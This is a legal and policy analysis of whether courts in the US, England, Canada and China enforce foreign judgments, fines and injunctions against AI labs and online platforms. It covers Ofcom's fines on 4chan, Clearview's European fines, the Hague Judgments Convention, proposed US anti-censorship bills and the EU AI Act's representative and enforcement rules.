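The uniform acts exclude fines and penalties for this reason. They would exclude the Garante's fine on Clearview, since it punishes a breach of public law and the money goes to the state. The fine may also fall outside the acts because they cover judgments of courts and other adjudicative bodies, and the Garante is a regulator. A regulator can ask a court in its own country to turn an unpaid fine into a debt. Katten's *A (Byrne &) Storm is Brewing* (2025) lists this as an option for Ofcom. That would deal with the second problem, but the payment would still be a punishment. The federal judge who dismissed 4chan's suit against Ofcom in September 2026 remarked that American courts "are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments" (quoted in Byrne, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 2026).

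The exceptions are narrow. Some treaties on mutual legal assistance provide for the enforcement of fines. A US federal statute from 2000 lets certain governments ask the Attorney General to seek enforcement of a foreign forfeiture or confiscation judgment, but the Attorney General can decline. A regulator has a better chance if it sues for compensation on behalf of the people the lab harmed. According to the official comments on the 2005 Act, such a judgment does not become penal just because a government agency brought the case.

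Private claimants can sometimes collect money that looks much like a fine. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy*, the owner of the rights in photographs of Picasso's works had won a copyright case in Paris against Alan Wofsy, an art publisher in California. The French court ordered Wofsy to stop using the photographs and set an *astreinte*, a sum payable to the claimant for each breach, which came to €2 million in total. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that the *astreinte* was not a fine or penalty under California's version of the uniform act, because it served the claimant's private interest in compliance. A claimant who cannot get an injunction enforced in California may therefore be able to collect the money that builds up when the lab disobeys it. This works only if the first country's law pays that money to the claimant, and in England and Canada fines for disobeying a court normally go to the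 state.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Courts in England, Canada and other countries with English-derived law traditionally enforced foreign judgments only for a fixed sum of money, so a claimant with an injunction had to sue again in the defendant's country. The Supreme Court of Canada reconsidered that rule in *Pro Swing v. Elta Golf* (2006). Pro Swing sold golf clubs in Ohio under the trademark Trident, and Elta sold clubs called Rident online from Ontario. An Ohio federal court turned their settlement into an order that Elta stop selling the clubs. When Elta allegedly kept selling them, the court found it in contempt and ordered it to account for its sales. According to Conflict of Laws' *Supreme Court of Canada Decision on Foreign Non-Monetary Orders*, an Ontario judge enforced both orders, but the province's appeal court refused.

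York University's *Taking a Swing at Pro Swing Inc v Elta Golf Inc* (2007) reports that all the Supreme Court judges agreed the fixed-sum rule should go, but they voted four to three against enforcing the orders before them. The majority regarded contempt as close to a criminal penalty, and it was unclear whether the settlement covered sales outside the United States. A Canadian court should consider, among other things, whether the foreign order is final and clear, whether it affects people who were not in the case, and whether enforcing it would take more of the court's time than a Canadian claimant could expect. Mondaq's *Are the Injunctions of Non-Canadian Courts Enforceable in Canada* criticizes this guidance for leaving it unclear which orders will pass. Cambridge LLP's *Texas Injunction Enforced in Ontario* describes a 2018 case in which an Ontario court enforced a Texas injunction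 and the accompanying money judgments against an individual and a company in the province.

These criteria suggest that the wording of an order against a lab matters a good deal. An order to delete a named dataset is fairly clear, and an expert could check compliance in a few days, at least on the machines the lab discloses. An order to retrain a model until it no longer produces recognisable film characters meets the criteria much less well. Somebody would have to decide how close a resemblance is too close and test the model again after each update, and the Canadian court would have to settle disputes about the results. An order that covers users everywhere would also affect people with no part in the case.

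American courts can recognise foreign injunctions, although the uniform acts cover only money judgments. Transnational Litigation Blog notes that courts regularly recognise other judgments as a matter of comity. If a judgment both awards damages and forbids something, the court can apply the relevant act to the damages and comity to the rest. Even if the court will not enforce the injunction, recognising it may prevent the lab from disputing the same facts again. The claimant could then ask the American court for its own injunction, if the claimant has a claim under American law.

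A lab can obey an order to withdraw from a foreign market without changing what it offers at home, so the order is in that respect easier for a home court to enforce. But most such orders come from regulators, and a home court that won't collect a regulator's fine is unlikely to enforce the regulator's ban.

### England

English courts are the hardest to persuade to enforce an order when the lab took no part in the foreign case. They ask whether the lab was present in the foreign country when the case began, had agreed in advance to the jurisdiction of that country's courts, or submitted to it by taking part. They disregard the foreign court's own reasons for taking jurisdiction.

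*Adams v Cape Industries* (1990) shows how strict the test is. Cape was an English company whose group mined asbestos in South Africa, supplied it to a factory in Texas, and marketed it in America through a subsidiary in Illinois. About 200 people won more than $15 million in damages from a Texas court after Cape declined to defend the case. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment. It held that a company is present abroad if it has had its own fixed place of business there for more than a minimal time, or if a representative has been carrying on the company's business from such a place. The Illinois subsidiary had been running its own business, not Cape's, so Cape had never been present. The court also rejected the claimants' argument that it should treat the group as a single company.

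In *Rubin v Eurofinance* (2012), which concerned a New York bankruptcy judgment, the UK Supreme Court declined to relax the rule. It considered Canada's looser test and left any such change to Parliament. A London lab that sells API access to Californians but has no office in California could therefore ignore a lawsuit there without putting its English assets at risk, even if the Californian court had jurisdiction under American law. If it did appear in court, it would have to argue only about jurisdiction. It would also lose this protection for any claim covered by a contract clause that chose California's courts.

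Even a lab that did take part has some protection in England. The courts apply their own version of the penal rule, and a 1980 statute bars them from enforcing judgments for multiplied damages, such as the triple damages that American competition law allows.

### Canada

In Canada, staying away is much riskier. Courts in the common-law provinces accept a foreign judgment if the dispute had a "real and substantial connection" with the foreign country, even if the defendant was never there. The Supreme Court adopted that test for judgments from other provinces in *Morguard v. De Savoye* (1990) and extended it to foreign countries in *Beals v. Saldanha* (2003).

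*Beals* shows the risk of ignoring a foreign lawsuit. Ontario residents sold a plot in Florida for $8,000. The buyers sued in Florida over a mistake about which plot it was, and the sellers stopped defending the case. A jury awarded $260,000, which had grown with interest to about C$800,000 by the time of the Ontario trial. The Supreme Court enforced the judgment by six votes to three. It kept the defences of fraud, unfair procedure and public policy narrow, and held that the size of the award was not a reason to refuse. A Toronto lab that ignored a California lawsuit over images it had delivered to users there would face much the same result.

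Canadian courts may also enforce orders against labs based elsewhere. In *Chevron v. Yaiguaje* (2015), Ecuadorian villagers who had won a $9.5 billion judgment in Ecuador against Chevron, an American oil company, asked an Ontario court to enforce it. The Supreme Court of Canada held that only the Ecuadorian court needed a real connection with the case, so the villagers could proceed in Ontario although the events had nothing to do with the province. They collected nothing there, because the Ontario Court of Appeal held in 2018 that the assets of Chevron's Canadian subsidiary did not belong to the parent that owed the money. A lab's creditor would also need to find property in Canada that belongs to the company named in the judgment.

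### China

A Chinese court needs a treaty or reciprocity before it can recognise a foreign judgment. Legal 500, a publisher of guides to legal practice, counts 37 countries whose treaties with China provided for recognising judgments as of April 2026. France, Italy, Spain and Brazil are on the list, but the United States, the UK and Canada are not. Italy's treaty would not have helped the Garante collect a fine from a Chinese lab, because the regime covers civil and commercial disputes. An Italian author would have a better chance of enforcing a damages award.

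Reciprocity used to be a serious obstacle for judgments from countries without a treaty with China, because Chinese courts looked for an earlier case in which the foreign country had enforced a Chinese judgment. Under guidance the Supreme People's Court issued in 2022, it is enough that the foreign country's law would allow enforcement. The Shanghai Maritime Court recognised English decisions on that basis without requiring an English precedent. The studios could point to California's uniform act, which doesn't discriminate against Chinese judgments. A court in Wuhan also enforced a Californian money judgment in 2017, before the guidance.

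The studios' subject matter, intellectual property, would not necessarily prevent enforcement either. Conflict of Laws' *List of China's Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments [2025 Update]* (2026) reports that a Beijing court enforced a South Korean judgment on intellectual property. It also reports that a Chinese court refused to enforce an American default judgment against a solar company that had an arbitration agreement with the claimant. The court held that the company had not given up its right to arbitrate by failing to appear.

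MiniMax would have several arguments against enforcement. The Chinese court must find that the dispute had an "appropriate connection" with California, and neither a trademark application nor advertising is certain to be enough. It must also find that the defendant was lawfully summoned. China does not accept service by email from abroad, so email service approved by an American judge may save a studio a year but leave it with a judgment it cannot enforce in China. If the damages clearly exceed the actual loss, the court can refuse to enforce the excess. That could remove a large part of the studios' award, because American copyright law lets a jury award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed without proof of loss.

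A Chinese court can also refuse recognition if it would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. In a case that depends on reciprocity, the court cannot rule until the high court above it and the Supreme People's Court have reviewed its proposed decision. That review gives central authorities a say in whether a judgment against a prominent AI company is enforced. Legal 500 finds nothing in Chinese law that rules out enforcing foreign injunctions, but there are few published examples, and interim orders are not eligible. In one case the Shanghai Financial Court enforced the money portions of Singaporean judgments but left out an order to hand over share certificates.

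### When an order about outputs is an order about speech

Courts in any country can refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that offends their public policy. American courts are reluctant to do this in ordinary commercial cases but more willing when the judgment concerns speech, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much speech that other countries forbid.

In *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff* (1995), a federal court in Washington, D.C., refused to enforce a £240,000 English libel award against Vladimir Matusevitch, who had moved to the United States. He had accused Vladimir Telnikoff, another Russian émigré, of racism in a letter to a London newspaper. The court refused because English law had made Matusevitch prove his defence without requiring Telnikoff to show fault. Two years later, Maryland's highest court agreed that the judgment offended the state's public policy.

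Congress made this approach compulsory for defamation in 2010 with the SPEECH Act. An American court may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. The Act's definition of defamation covers most false statements that damage someone's reputation, so it probably covers a criminal record invented by a chatbot. In 2025 a Georgia court dismissed a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement, partly because the user who saw the statement did not believe it and OpenAI had warned of errors. An American court would be unlikely to enforce a foreign judgment for a claimant in Walters's position.

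The statute also requires a foreign defamation judgment against an online service to be consistent with section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for what others post. In 2017 a Californian court relied on section 230 to temporarily block enforcement of the Canadian order in *Google v. Equustek*. Section 230 may not cover text generated by a company's own model, since the company is then arguably the author.

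For speech other than defamation, lawyers often cite the dispute between Yahoo and LICRA, a French anti-racism group. In 2000 a Paris judge ordered Yahoo to prevent people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay. A federal judge in California declared the order unenforceable under the First Amendment, but in 2006 the Ninth Circuit overturned that ruling and dismissed Yahoo's suit by six votes to five. Three of the six judges found no jurisdiction over the French groups, and the other three thought the dispute was not ready for decision. By then Yahoo had changed its policy, and nobody had tried to collect the penalty. The three judges who thought the dispute was not ready also thought an American court would probably treat the penalty as penal. The appeals court did not decide whether the First Amendment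 protects an American company from an order that concerns only what people in France can see.

These cases are harder to apply to AI models, because American courts have not been sure that a model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage of the case. A lab can argue more plausibly that it speaks through the rules it sets for a model, or that its users have a right to receive the answers. If a foreign court ordered an American lab to stop its model from criticising a government, an American court would very likely use one of these grounds to refuse enforcement.

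Orders about how a lab obtains and copies material look more like regulation of conduct. Clearview has argued that collecting public photographs is protected speech, and an Illinois judge accepted in 2021 that the First Amendment was relevant but allowed a privacy suit to proceed. Copyright orders are a mixed case. In *Sarl Louis Feraud v. Viewfinder* (2007), French fashion houses sought to enforce judgments against an American website that had published photographs of their shows. The federal appeals court in New York held that a judge must ask whether the American fair use doctrine, which permits some copying without permission, would have protected the website. The Ninth Circuit considered fair use in the Picasso case in 2022, found that Wofsy's copying did not qualify, and ruled against him.

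OpenAI could use the same argument against an Ontario copyright judgment. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated ones was not. If higher courts agree about training, OpenAI could say that Ontario had punished something the First Amendment protects. The publishers would reply that fair use is mostly ordinary copyright policy, and that a difference between two countries' laws is not alone a ground for refusing enforcement. Their contract claim avoids much of this dispute, so they have a reason to ask the Ontario court to assess damages for it separately.

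Congress may settle some of these questions by statute. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) describes a bill that would forbid American courts to enforce any foreign judgment, fine or order that carries out a foreign censorship law. The bill was still a proposal on 18 November, when Inserra's *The GRANITE Act* (2026) argued for it. It would change little for regulators' fines, because the penal rule is already an obstacle to enforcing them. It could matter more for private judgments and injunctions about a model's outputs, depending on how courts read the bill's definition of censorship.

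Chinese courts, like American ones, protect a national policy on speech. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the public interest exception would apply to a foreign order requiring a Chinese chatbot to answer questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen accurately.

### The Hague Judgments Convention

A treaty could replace these varying rules, and the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is the main attempt. Each member must enforce civil and commercial judgments from other members if the case had one of the listed connections to the country that issued the judgment, and may refuse only on limited grounds. The convention covers injunctions as well as money judgments, but not interim orders. HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025) notes that, unlike the 2005 Hague convention, the 2019 convention covers many cases in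 which the parties never agreed on a court.

The Convention excludes most of what claimants want from AI labs. Stephens Scown, an English law firm, lists defamation, privacy, intellectual property and some competition claims among the exclusions. The Convention also excludes tax and administrative matters, so Katten doubts that Ofcom could use it to collect a fine, even after an English court had turned the fine into a debt. For harm outside a contract, the list of connections covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and the act that caused the harm must have taken place in the country that gave the judgment. Someone harmed by a chatbot in London would struggle to meet that condition if the lab had trained and run the model in Paris.

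Judgments on contract claims are easier to enforce. If a French lab fails to deliver a service it promised to perform in England, and an English court awards the customer damages, a French court must normally enforce the award. The lab can resist enforcement if its dealings clearly had no purposeful and substantial connection with England. The rule applies only if the customer started the case after the Convention took effect between the two countries on 1 July 2025.

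The Convention's membership is a second limitation. As of July 2026, it bound the European Union except Denmark, along with the UK, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra, according to the status table kept by HCCH, the intergovernmental body in The Hague that drafts these treaties. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified it. China and Canada have not signed. The United States and China, which have the most advanced labs, are outside the Convention, so it would not help the Toronto publishers or the Hollywood studios.

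### Four orders in four countries

The table covers a lab that has its money and computers in the country named at the top, had no office in the country that issued the order, and either objected to jurisdiction there or did not take part in the case.

| Order | United States | England | Canada (common-law provinces) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Usually enforceable if the first court had jurisdiction by American standards; speech and fair use may be defences | Usually unenforceable, unless the lab had agreed to the foreign court or the Hague Convention applies | Usually enforceable if the dispute had a real and substantial connection with the first country, even after a default | Enforceable with a treaty or reciprocity, lawful service and an appropriate connection; the court may cut the amount |
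| Regulator's fine | Unenforceable, apart from special treaties and statutes | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Outside the civil and commercial regime |
| Injunction to change or delete a model | Possible through comity; difficult if it restricts lawful speech | Unenforceable at common law; possible in the few cases that the Hague Convention covers | Possible if the order is final, clear and easy to supervise | Possible in principle, with few examples; interim orders excluded |
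| Withdrawal from the foreign market | Possible for a private injunction; very unlikely for a regulator's ban | As for other injunctions; a regulator's ban is unenforceable | Possible for a clear private injunction; very unlikely for a regulator's ban | Uncertain for a private injunction; a regulator's ban is outside the regime |

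## Do companies with no local assets pay a foreign regulator's fines?

Most companies with no local assets don't pay a foreign regulator's fines, on the limited evidence available. Few regulators publish what they collect from companies abroad. The most useful figures come from Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires many websites and apps with UK users, wherever they are based, to assess the risk of illegal content and to keep children away from pornography.

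### Two payers out of eleven

*Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026), reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by 6 October 2026, totalling more than £7 million. Two of the providers had paid, for a total of £135,000, a little under 2% of the amount imposed.

Most of the fined companies are foreign. Ofcom has separately disclosed that between April 2025 and June 2026 it fined nine companies that were based outside the UK or did not state where they were based. Those fines totalled £6.1 million before daily penalties. Griffiths does not say where the two payers are based, so they may not be foreign. In an earlier count for the radio station LBC, Hoddinott and Storey found that one of six companies had paid its fine, which was £55,000. Ofcom had fined Itai Tech, which ran an AI "nudification" site, that amount in November 2025,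 so Itai Tech was probably the payer.

The share may rise, because some of the fines are recent and Ofcom has begun pursuing every company that missed its deadline. Slow payment is also common among companies that a regulator can easily reach. IAPP cites a 2024 finding by the Irish Independent that Ireland's data protection regulator had collected a small fraction of its fines from the previous five years. Many of the companies it fines have their European headquarters in Dublin, but they can delay payment by appealing.

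If a company that hasn't paid a fine has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment that turns the fine into a debt and send bailiffs to seize property. If the assets are abroad, Ofcom often needs foreign police and private investigators to find people and assets it can act against. Griffiths reports that some providers have registered in places where the company register reveals little about them, apparently to avoid enforcement. Ofcom must also serve papers on somebody and persuade a foreign court to recognise the UK judgment, but the penal rule makes recognition unlikely.

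Ofcom can also ask a UK court to order other companies to cut off a site, but only while the site is breaching its duties. A site that introduces age checks or blocks UK users can therefore leave its fine unpaid without risking such an order. Griffiths suggests that Parliament let Ofcom seek these orders for non-payment alone.

Some companies have changed their behaviour without paying. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee on 20 October. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the political blog Guido Fawkes, which reported Dawes as saying that four of the nine non-payers had geo-blocked the UK and three were carrying on as before. The blog describes the 11 providers as 11 fines, but its figures otherwise match the letter.

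Companies may also comply before any fine arrives. Ofcom (2026) fined Youngtek Solutions, which runs four pornography sites, £600,000 in May 2026 for a breach that had ended the previous September. Youngtek has since introduced age checks on all four sites. Another pornography provider had brought in checks by the time Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000 in September. Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the next phase of Ofcom's work was "not just fines or keeping score" but changing behaviour (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026). Ofcom has an interest in being judged by changes in behaviour, but they are a reasonable measure of a law meant to protect users.

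These figures may not apply to AI labs. The fined providers are mostly small sites, many of them pornographic, which Ofcom chose because they posed specific risks to UK users. A large lab has named executives, investors and business customers, so it would find it hard to hide behind a registered company name. Griffiths predicts that larger firms will be more likely to pay and to have UK assets, but Ofcom had little experience of fining them. The figures probably apply better to the makers of apps like ClothOff than to OpenAI or MiniMax.

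### 4chan v. Ofcom

The best-documented refusal to pay comes from 4chan, an anonymous American message board with no staff, operations or computers outside the United States. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes the court's account of why Ofcom, the UK regulator, thought the Online Safety Act applied anyway. The site told advertisers that it had over 20 million visitors a month and that more than 7% of its users (about 1.4 million people) were in the UK, its second-largest audience.

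On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan a notice demanding its written assessment of the risk of illegal content. Ofcom also asked for the company's worldwide revenue, which the regulator uses to calculate the maximum fine. According to 4chan, the first notice warned that failing to comply could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, and up to two years in prison. 4chan did not supply the information. In August Ofcom told 4chan that it planned to impose a fine, and 4chan responded that the First Amendment protected it and that Ofcom had not served the papers properly.

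Ofcom imposed the fine on 13 October 2025. It was £20,000, plus £100 for each day of further silence, up to 60 days. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms that the daily penalty reached its maximum of £6,000. On 19 March 2026 Ofcom imposed three more fines:

- £450,000 for lacking age checks to keep children from pornography
- £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content
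- £20,000 for not explaining in its terms of service how it protects users from such content

The fixed fines and the first daily penalty total £546,000. Wilkins (2026), in *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan*, reports that Ofcom also set new daily penalties, including £500 for the missing age checks and £200 for the missing risk assessment, each for at most 60 days. Those two could add another £42,000.

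When Ofcom again demanded the £520,000 it had fined 4chan in March, the site's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

By then 4chan had sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C., filing on 27 August 2025 together with Lolcow, the company behind another American forum, Kiwi Farms. Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025) reports that they wanted permanent injunctions and a declaration that the Act was unenforceable against them. The obstacle was the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the federal statute that protects foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits in American courts.

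The forums argued that Ofcom fell within the statute's exception for commercial activity. Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void* says they compared the regulator to a private industry group. Ofcom replied that investigating and punishing breaches of the law is a core function of government. It also argued that the forums could appeal in the UK and that comity counted against their suit. The forums answered that no UK court could decide what legal effect Ofcom's orders have in America.

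Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026, holding that Ofcom was immune because it was acting as a regulator. He said the companies had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether the demands violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect its fines.

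The judge said that if Ofcom tried to collect, it would probably have to do so in the United States, since the companies have nothing abroad, and the companies could then defend themselves in an American court. The judge noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, citing the *Matusevitch* libel case, and added that if the judgment was penal, the companies might "find a receptive audience" even without a constitutional argument.

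These remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they do not bind another court. Byrne notes that neither side had argued the penal point, but still reads the remarks as effectively ending Ofcom's chances of collecting. Given the penal rule, Byrne is probably right about the result. The constitutional argument is less certain than Byrne suggests, at least for the largest fine. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, so an American court might not find the UK's demand for age checks repugnant. 4chan could respond that it is a general forum and that the Texas law covers only sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material.

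Ofcom welcomed the dismissal, which leaves it free to keep enforcing the Act under UK law. It says the Act protects only people in the UK and does not require a site to restrict what people elsewhere can see. 4chan could therefore comply by treating UK visitors differently, or by blocking them, as Kiwi Farms did. Katten report that Ofcom then suspended its inquiry into Kiwi Farms. Dawes conceded to the Commons committee that if foreign courts obstruct enforcement, there may come a point where "we won't be able to recover that money".

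Ofcom can still ask a UK court to have 4chan blocked, which would cut the company off from its second-largest audience but would not make it pay the fines. Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, writes that the company has "already priced that in" and would regard a block as the UK censoring its own people and internet providers.

### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

Judge Contreras pointed out that Congress could expose foreign regulators to lawsuits in the United States. Two bills would do so. Representative Michael Rulli introduced the GRANITE Act in the House on 27 August 2026, and it has a companion bill in the Senate. Representative Warren Davidson introduced the HOMEFRONT Act on 8 September. Both were pending in October and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

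GRANITE and HOMEFRONT would both ban the enforcement of foreign censorship orders and let Americans sue the foreign government behind them. Byrne (2026) compares the two bills in *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act* and supports both. GRANITE would let an American target ask for a declaration that the order is unenforceable as soon as somebody serves the demand or purports to. HOMEFRONT would also offer an injunction, legal fees and $25,000 in damages, but only once an order has been "entered". Its text refers to measures "issued by a foreign court", so it might not cover a fine that Ofcom imposes itself. Byrne suggests adding "or a foreign state" to close that gap.

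HOMEFRONT would also bar American officials from helping to investigate violations of foreign censorship laws or enforce those laws, and bar extradition for violations, if the First Amendment would protect the conduct. It would let a company contest a case abroad without giving up its right to argue at home that the foreign court lacked jurisdiction, a right it now risks losing.

State legislators started earlier. Byrne co-wrote a Wyoming version with minimum damages of $1 million. The state's House passed it 46 to 12 in February 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. Wyoming legislators are expected to reintroduce it in 2027 without the right to sue, because state laws against foreign governments raise conflicts with federal law. A West Virginia bill also failed to advance, and New Hampshire has one on file.

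The right to sue under the bills would matter more to regulators than the ban on enforcement, and Byrne thinks the loss of immunity would strongly deter them. But an American company that won damages from Ofcom would still have to collect them, which is the problem Ofcom now has with its fines. If Ofcom has no assets in the United States, the company would have to ask a British court to enforce an American judgment against a British public body, and would be unlikely to succeed.

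The bills protect only Americans, so they would not help MiniMax. Their protection also depends on whether the First Amendment covers the conduct, so they would probably help more against a fine for a model's political opinions than against one for its use of personal data.

### Clearview AI

Clearview, the facial recognition company, is the closest AI case. European regulators objected to how it had gathered its data, a complaint they could also make about many AI labs. In 2022 the authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total more than €95 million.

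Italy had still collected none of its fine against Clearview in 2025, when Guido Scorza of the Garante told IAPP's conference that the international tools were "completely useless" even for notifying a foreign company of a decision. When the Dutch authority announced its own fine, it acknowledged that earlier ones had not changed Clearview's behaviour and said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. It is easier to enforce a penalty against a director who travels to Europe or owns property there than against a company with no customers or office in the EU.

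In the UK, by contrast, the company has fought its £7.5 million fine as far as the Court of Appeal. A final defeat would make it harder for other foreign companies to argue that UK data protection law does not cover them, but it would not help the Information Commissioner collect the fine in America.

Clearview has made concessions in the United States, where courts can enforce orders against it. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement that gave the people in its database a claim to 23% of the company's value. Both lawsuits alleged that Clearview had used people's faces without consent, which is similar to the complaint against it in Europe.

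### Comply, ignore the order or leave

ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) describes American companies as forced to "comply, pay, or limit market operations". ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, leaves out what 4chan did, which was to ignore the fine and keep serving users. A simple calculation shows when that makes financial sense. Complying is cheaper than ignoring the order if:

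cost of complying < (chance of collection × fine) + (chance of being shut out × profit from that country)

Suppose complying would cost a lab £5 million a year, the fine is £10 million, and the regulator has a 2% chance of collecting it. That is roughly the share of its fines by value that Ofcom had collected by October. The expected cost of the fine is then only £200,000. The table shows the lab's expected profit from the country over one year under each choice, assuming it faces no further fines if it leaves.

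| Lab | Profit from the country before these costs | Chance of being shut out | Comply | Ignore the order | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | £50m | 50% | **£45m** | £24.8m | £0 |
| Small market, block uncertain | £1m | 50% | −£4m | **£0.3m** | £0 |
| Small market, block likely | £1m | 90% | −£4m | −£0.1m | **£0** |
| Local data but no customers | £0 | Irrelevant | −£5m | **−£0.2m** | Not an option |

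In the large market, the risk of losing customers costs the lab £25 million, 125 times the expected cost of the fine. The lab would comply even if the regulator could never collect the fine, as long as the lab thought its chance of being shut out was above about 10%.

A company loses least by leaving a market when complying would cost more than the market is worth and the state is likely to block the service anyway. That may be why four of the companies that didn't pay Ofcom's fines geo-blocked the UK. 4chan is closer to the second row of the table, since its lawyer says it can tolerate a block. Ofcom wants to be able to seek blocks for unpaid fines. It may want this power because a site can currently adopt age checks, keep its UK profits and still not pay the fine for its earlier breach.

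The last row resembles Clearview's position in Europe. A lab with no customers there has no market to lose, and it cannot resolve the complaint by leaving, because the complaint is about data it already holds. With a 2% chance of collection, the fine would have to exceed £250 million before complying became cheaper. If the lab kept £10 million in a local bank account, the regulator could almost certainly collect, and the £10 million fine would be enough to make complying cheaper.

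The 2% figure is the weakest assumption. It comes from small sites and recent fines, and a regulator would probably be more likely to collect from a well-known lab with money in several countries. Large labs also face larger fines. The UK maximum of 10% of worldwide revenue would be £1 billion for a lab with revenue of £10 billion. Even with a 2% chance of paying, the expected cost would be £20 million, four times the cost of complying in the example.

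American companies seem to obey Ofcom more often than its chances of collecting a fine would alone suggest. The Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026) says that Ofcom had sent 197 formal demands for information to businesses with US addresses by April 2026, and that almost all of them complied. Byrne counts only four refusals, all by clients of Byrne's firm. Both want to show that Ofcom is coercing Americans. Answering a request for information also usually costs less than paying a fine or redesigning a service. Many of the companies that answered one probably did so because they had UK users they wanted to keep, or saw little reason to start a dispute with a regulator over it.

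An order to change a model could make staying in a market much less worthwhile. A website can add age checks for British visitors alone, so the cost stays in proportion to the British market. A lab ordered to remove personal data from a model's training may have to retrain the model it sells everywhere, or maintain a separate version for one country. A lab that would readily pay £5 million to keep £50 million of British profit might leave if the order required a £100 million training run.

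## What does a compulsory local representative change?

Ofcom has needed private investigators to find the people behind some of the companies it fined. A state can avoid that search by requiring foreign companies to appoint an authorised representative as a condition of market access. The representative is a person or firm inside the state that deals with the regulator for the company, such as a subsidiary, a law firm or a business that does this work for many clients. The regulator then has an address for its letters and someone who has to answer them. Whether the representative also helps the regulator collect a fine or change a model depends on how legislators wrote the duty.

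### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 2, these rules cover any lab that places such a model on the Union market. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, says this includes a lab that builds the model into its own product and offers the product in the Union. The institute thinks the rules may also cover a lab that sells its model only outside the Union, if a customer builds it into a product for Europeans, but no authority has yet confirmed that reading.

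Article 54, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires a lab established outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. The representative must check that the lab has written the required technical documentation and met its other duties, and keep a copy of the documentation for ten years. It must also give the authorities whatever they need to establish compliance and cooperate in any action they take over the model.

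The authorities may write to the representative instead of the lab. A notice to a representative in Vienna does not have to pass through the Chinese authorities, so a regulator would avoid the delays that the film studios expected in serving MiniMax. The studios would not benefit, because Article 54 only requires the representative to deal with public authorities.

If the representative has reason to think the lab is breaking the Act, it must resign and explain why to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office gets a warning from someone who has seen the lab's documents, but loses its local contact just when it needs one.

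### Powers and fines

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can ask a lab to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Labs have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

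The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators may ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it, and may make the lab switch off any logging that would record what they do. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a lab to keep a model off the market without first opening formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

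But if the model runs in Hangzhou, the evaluators can't access it without the lab's help. If the lab refuses, the Commission's main sanction is a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of the lab's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A lab with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, and one with €20 million could in theory owe three quarters of a year's revenue, although fines have to be proportionate. The Commission can fine a lab for breaching the Act's provisions, mishandling an information request, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 or refusing access for an evaluation.

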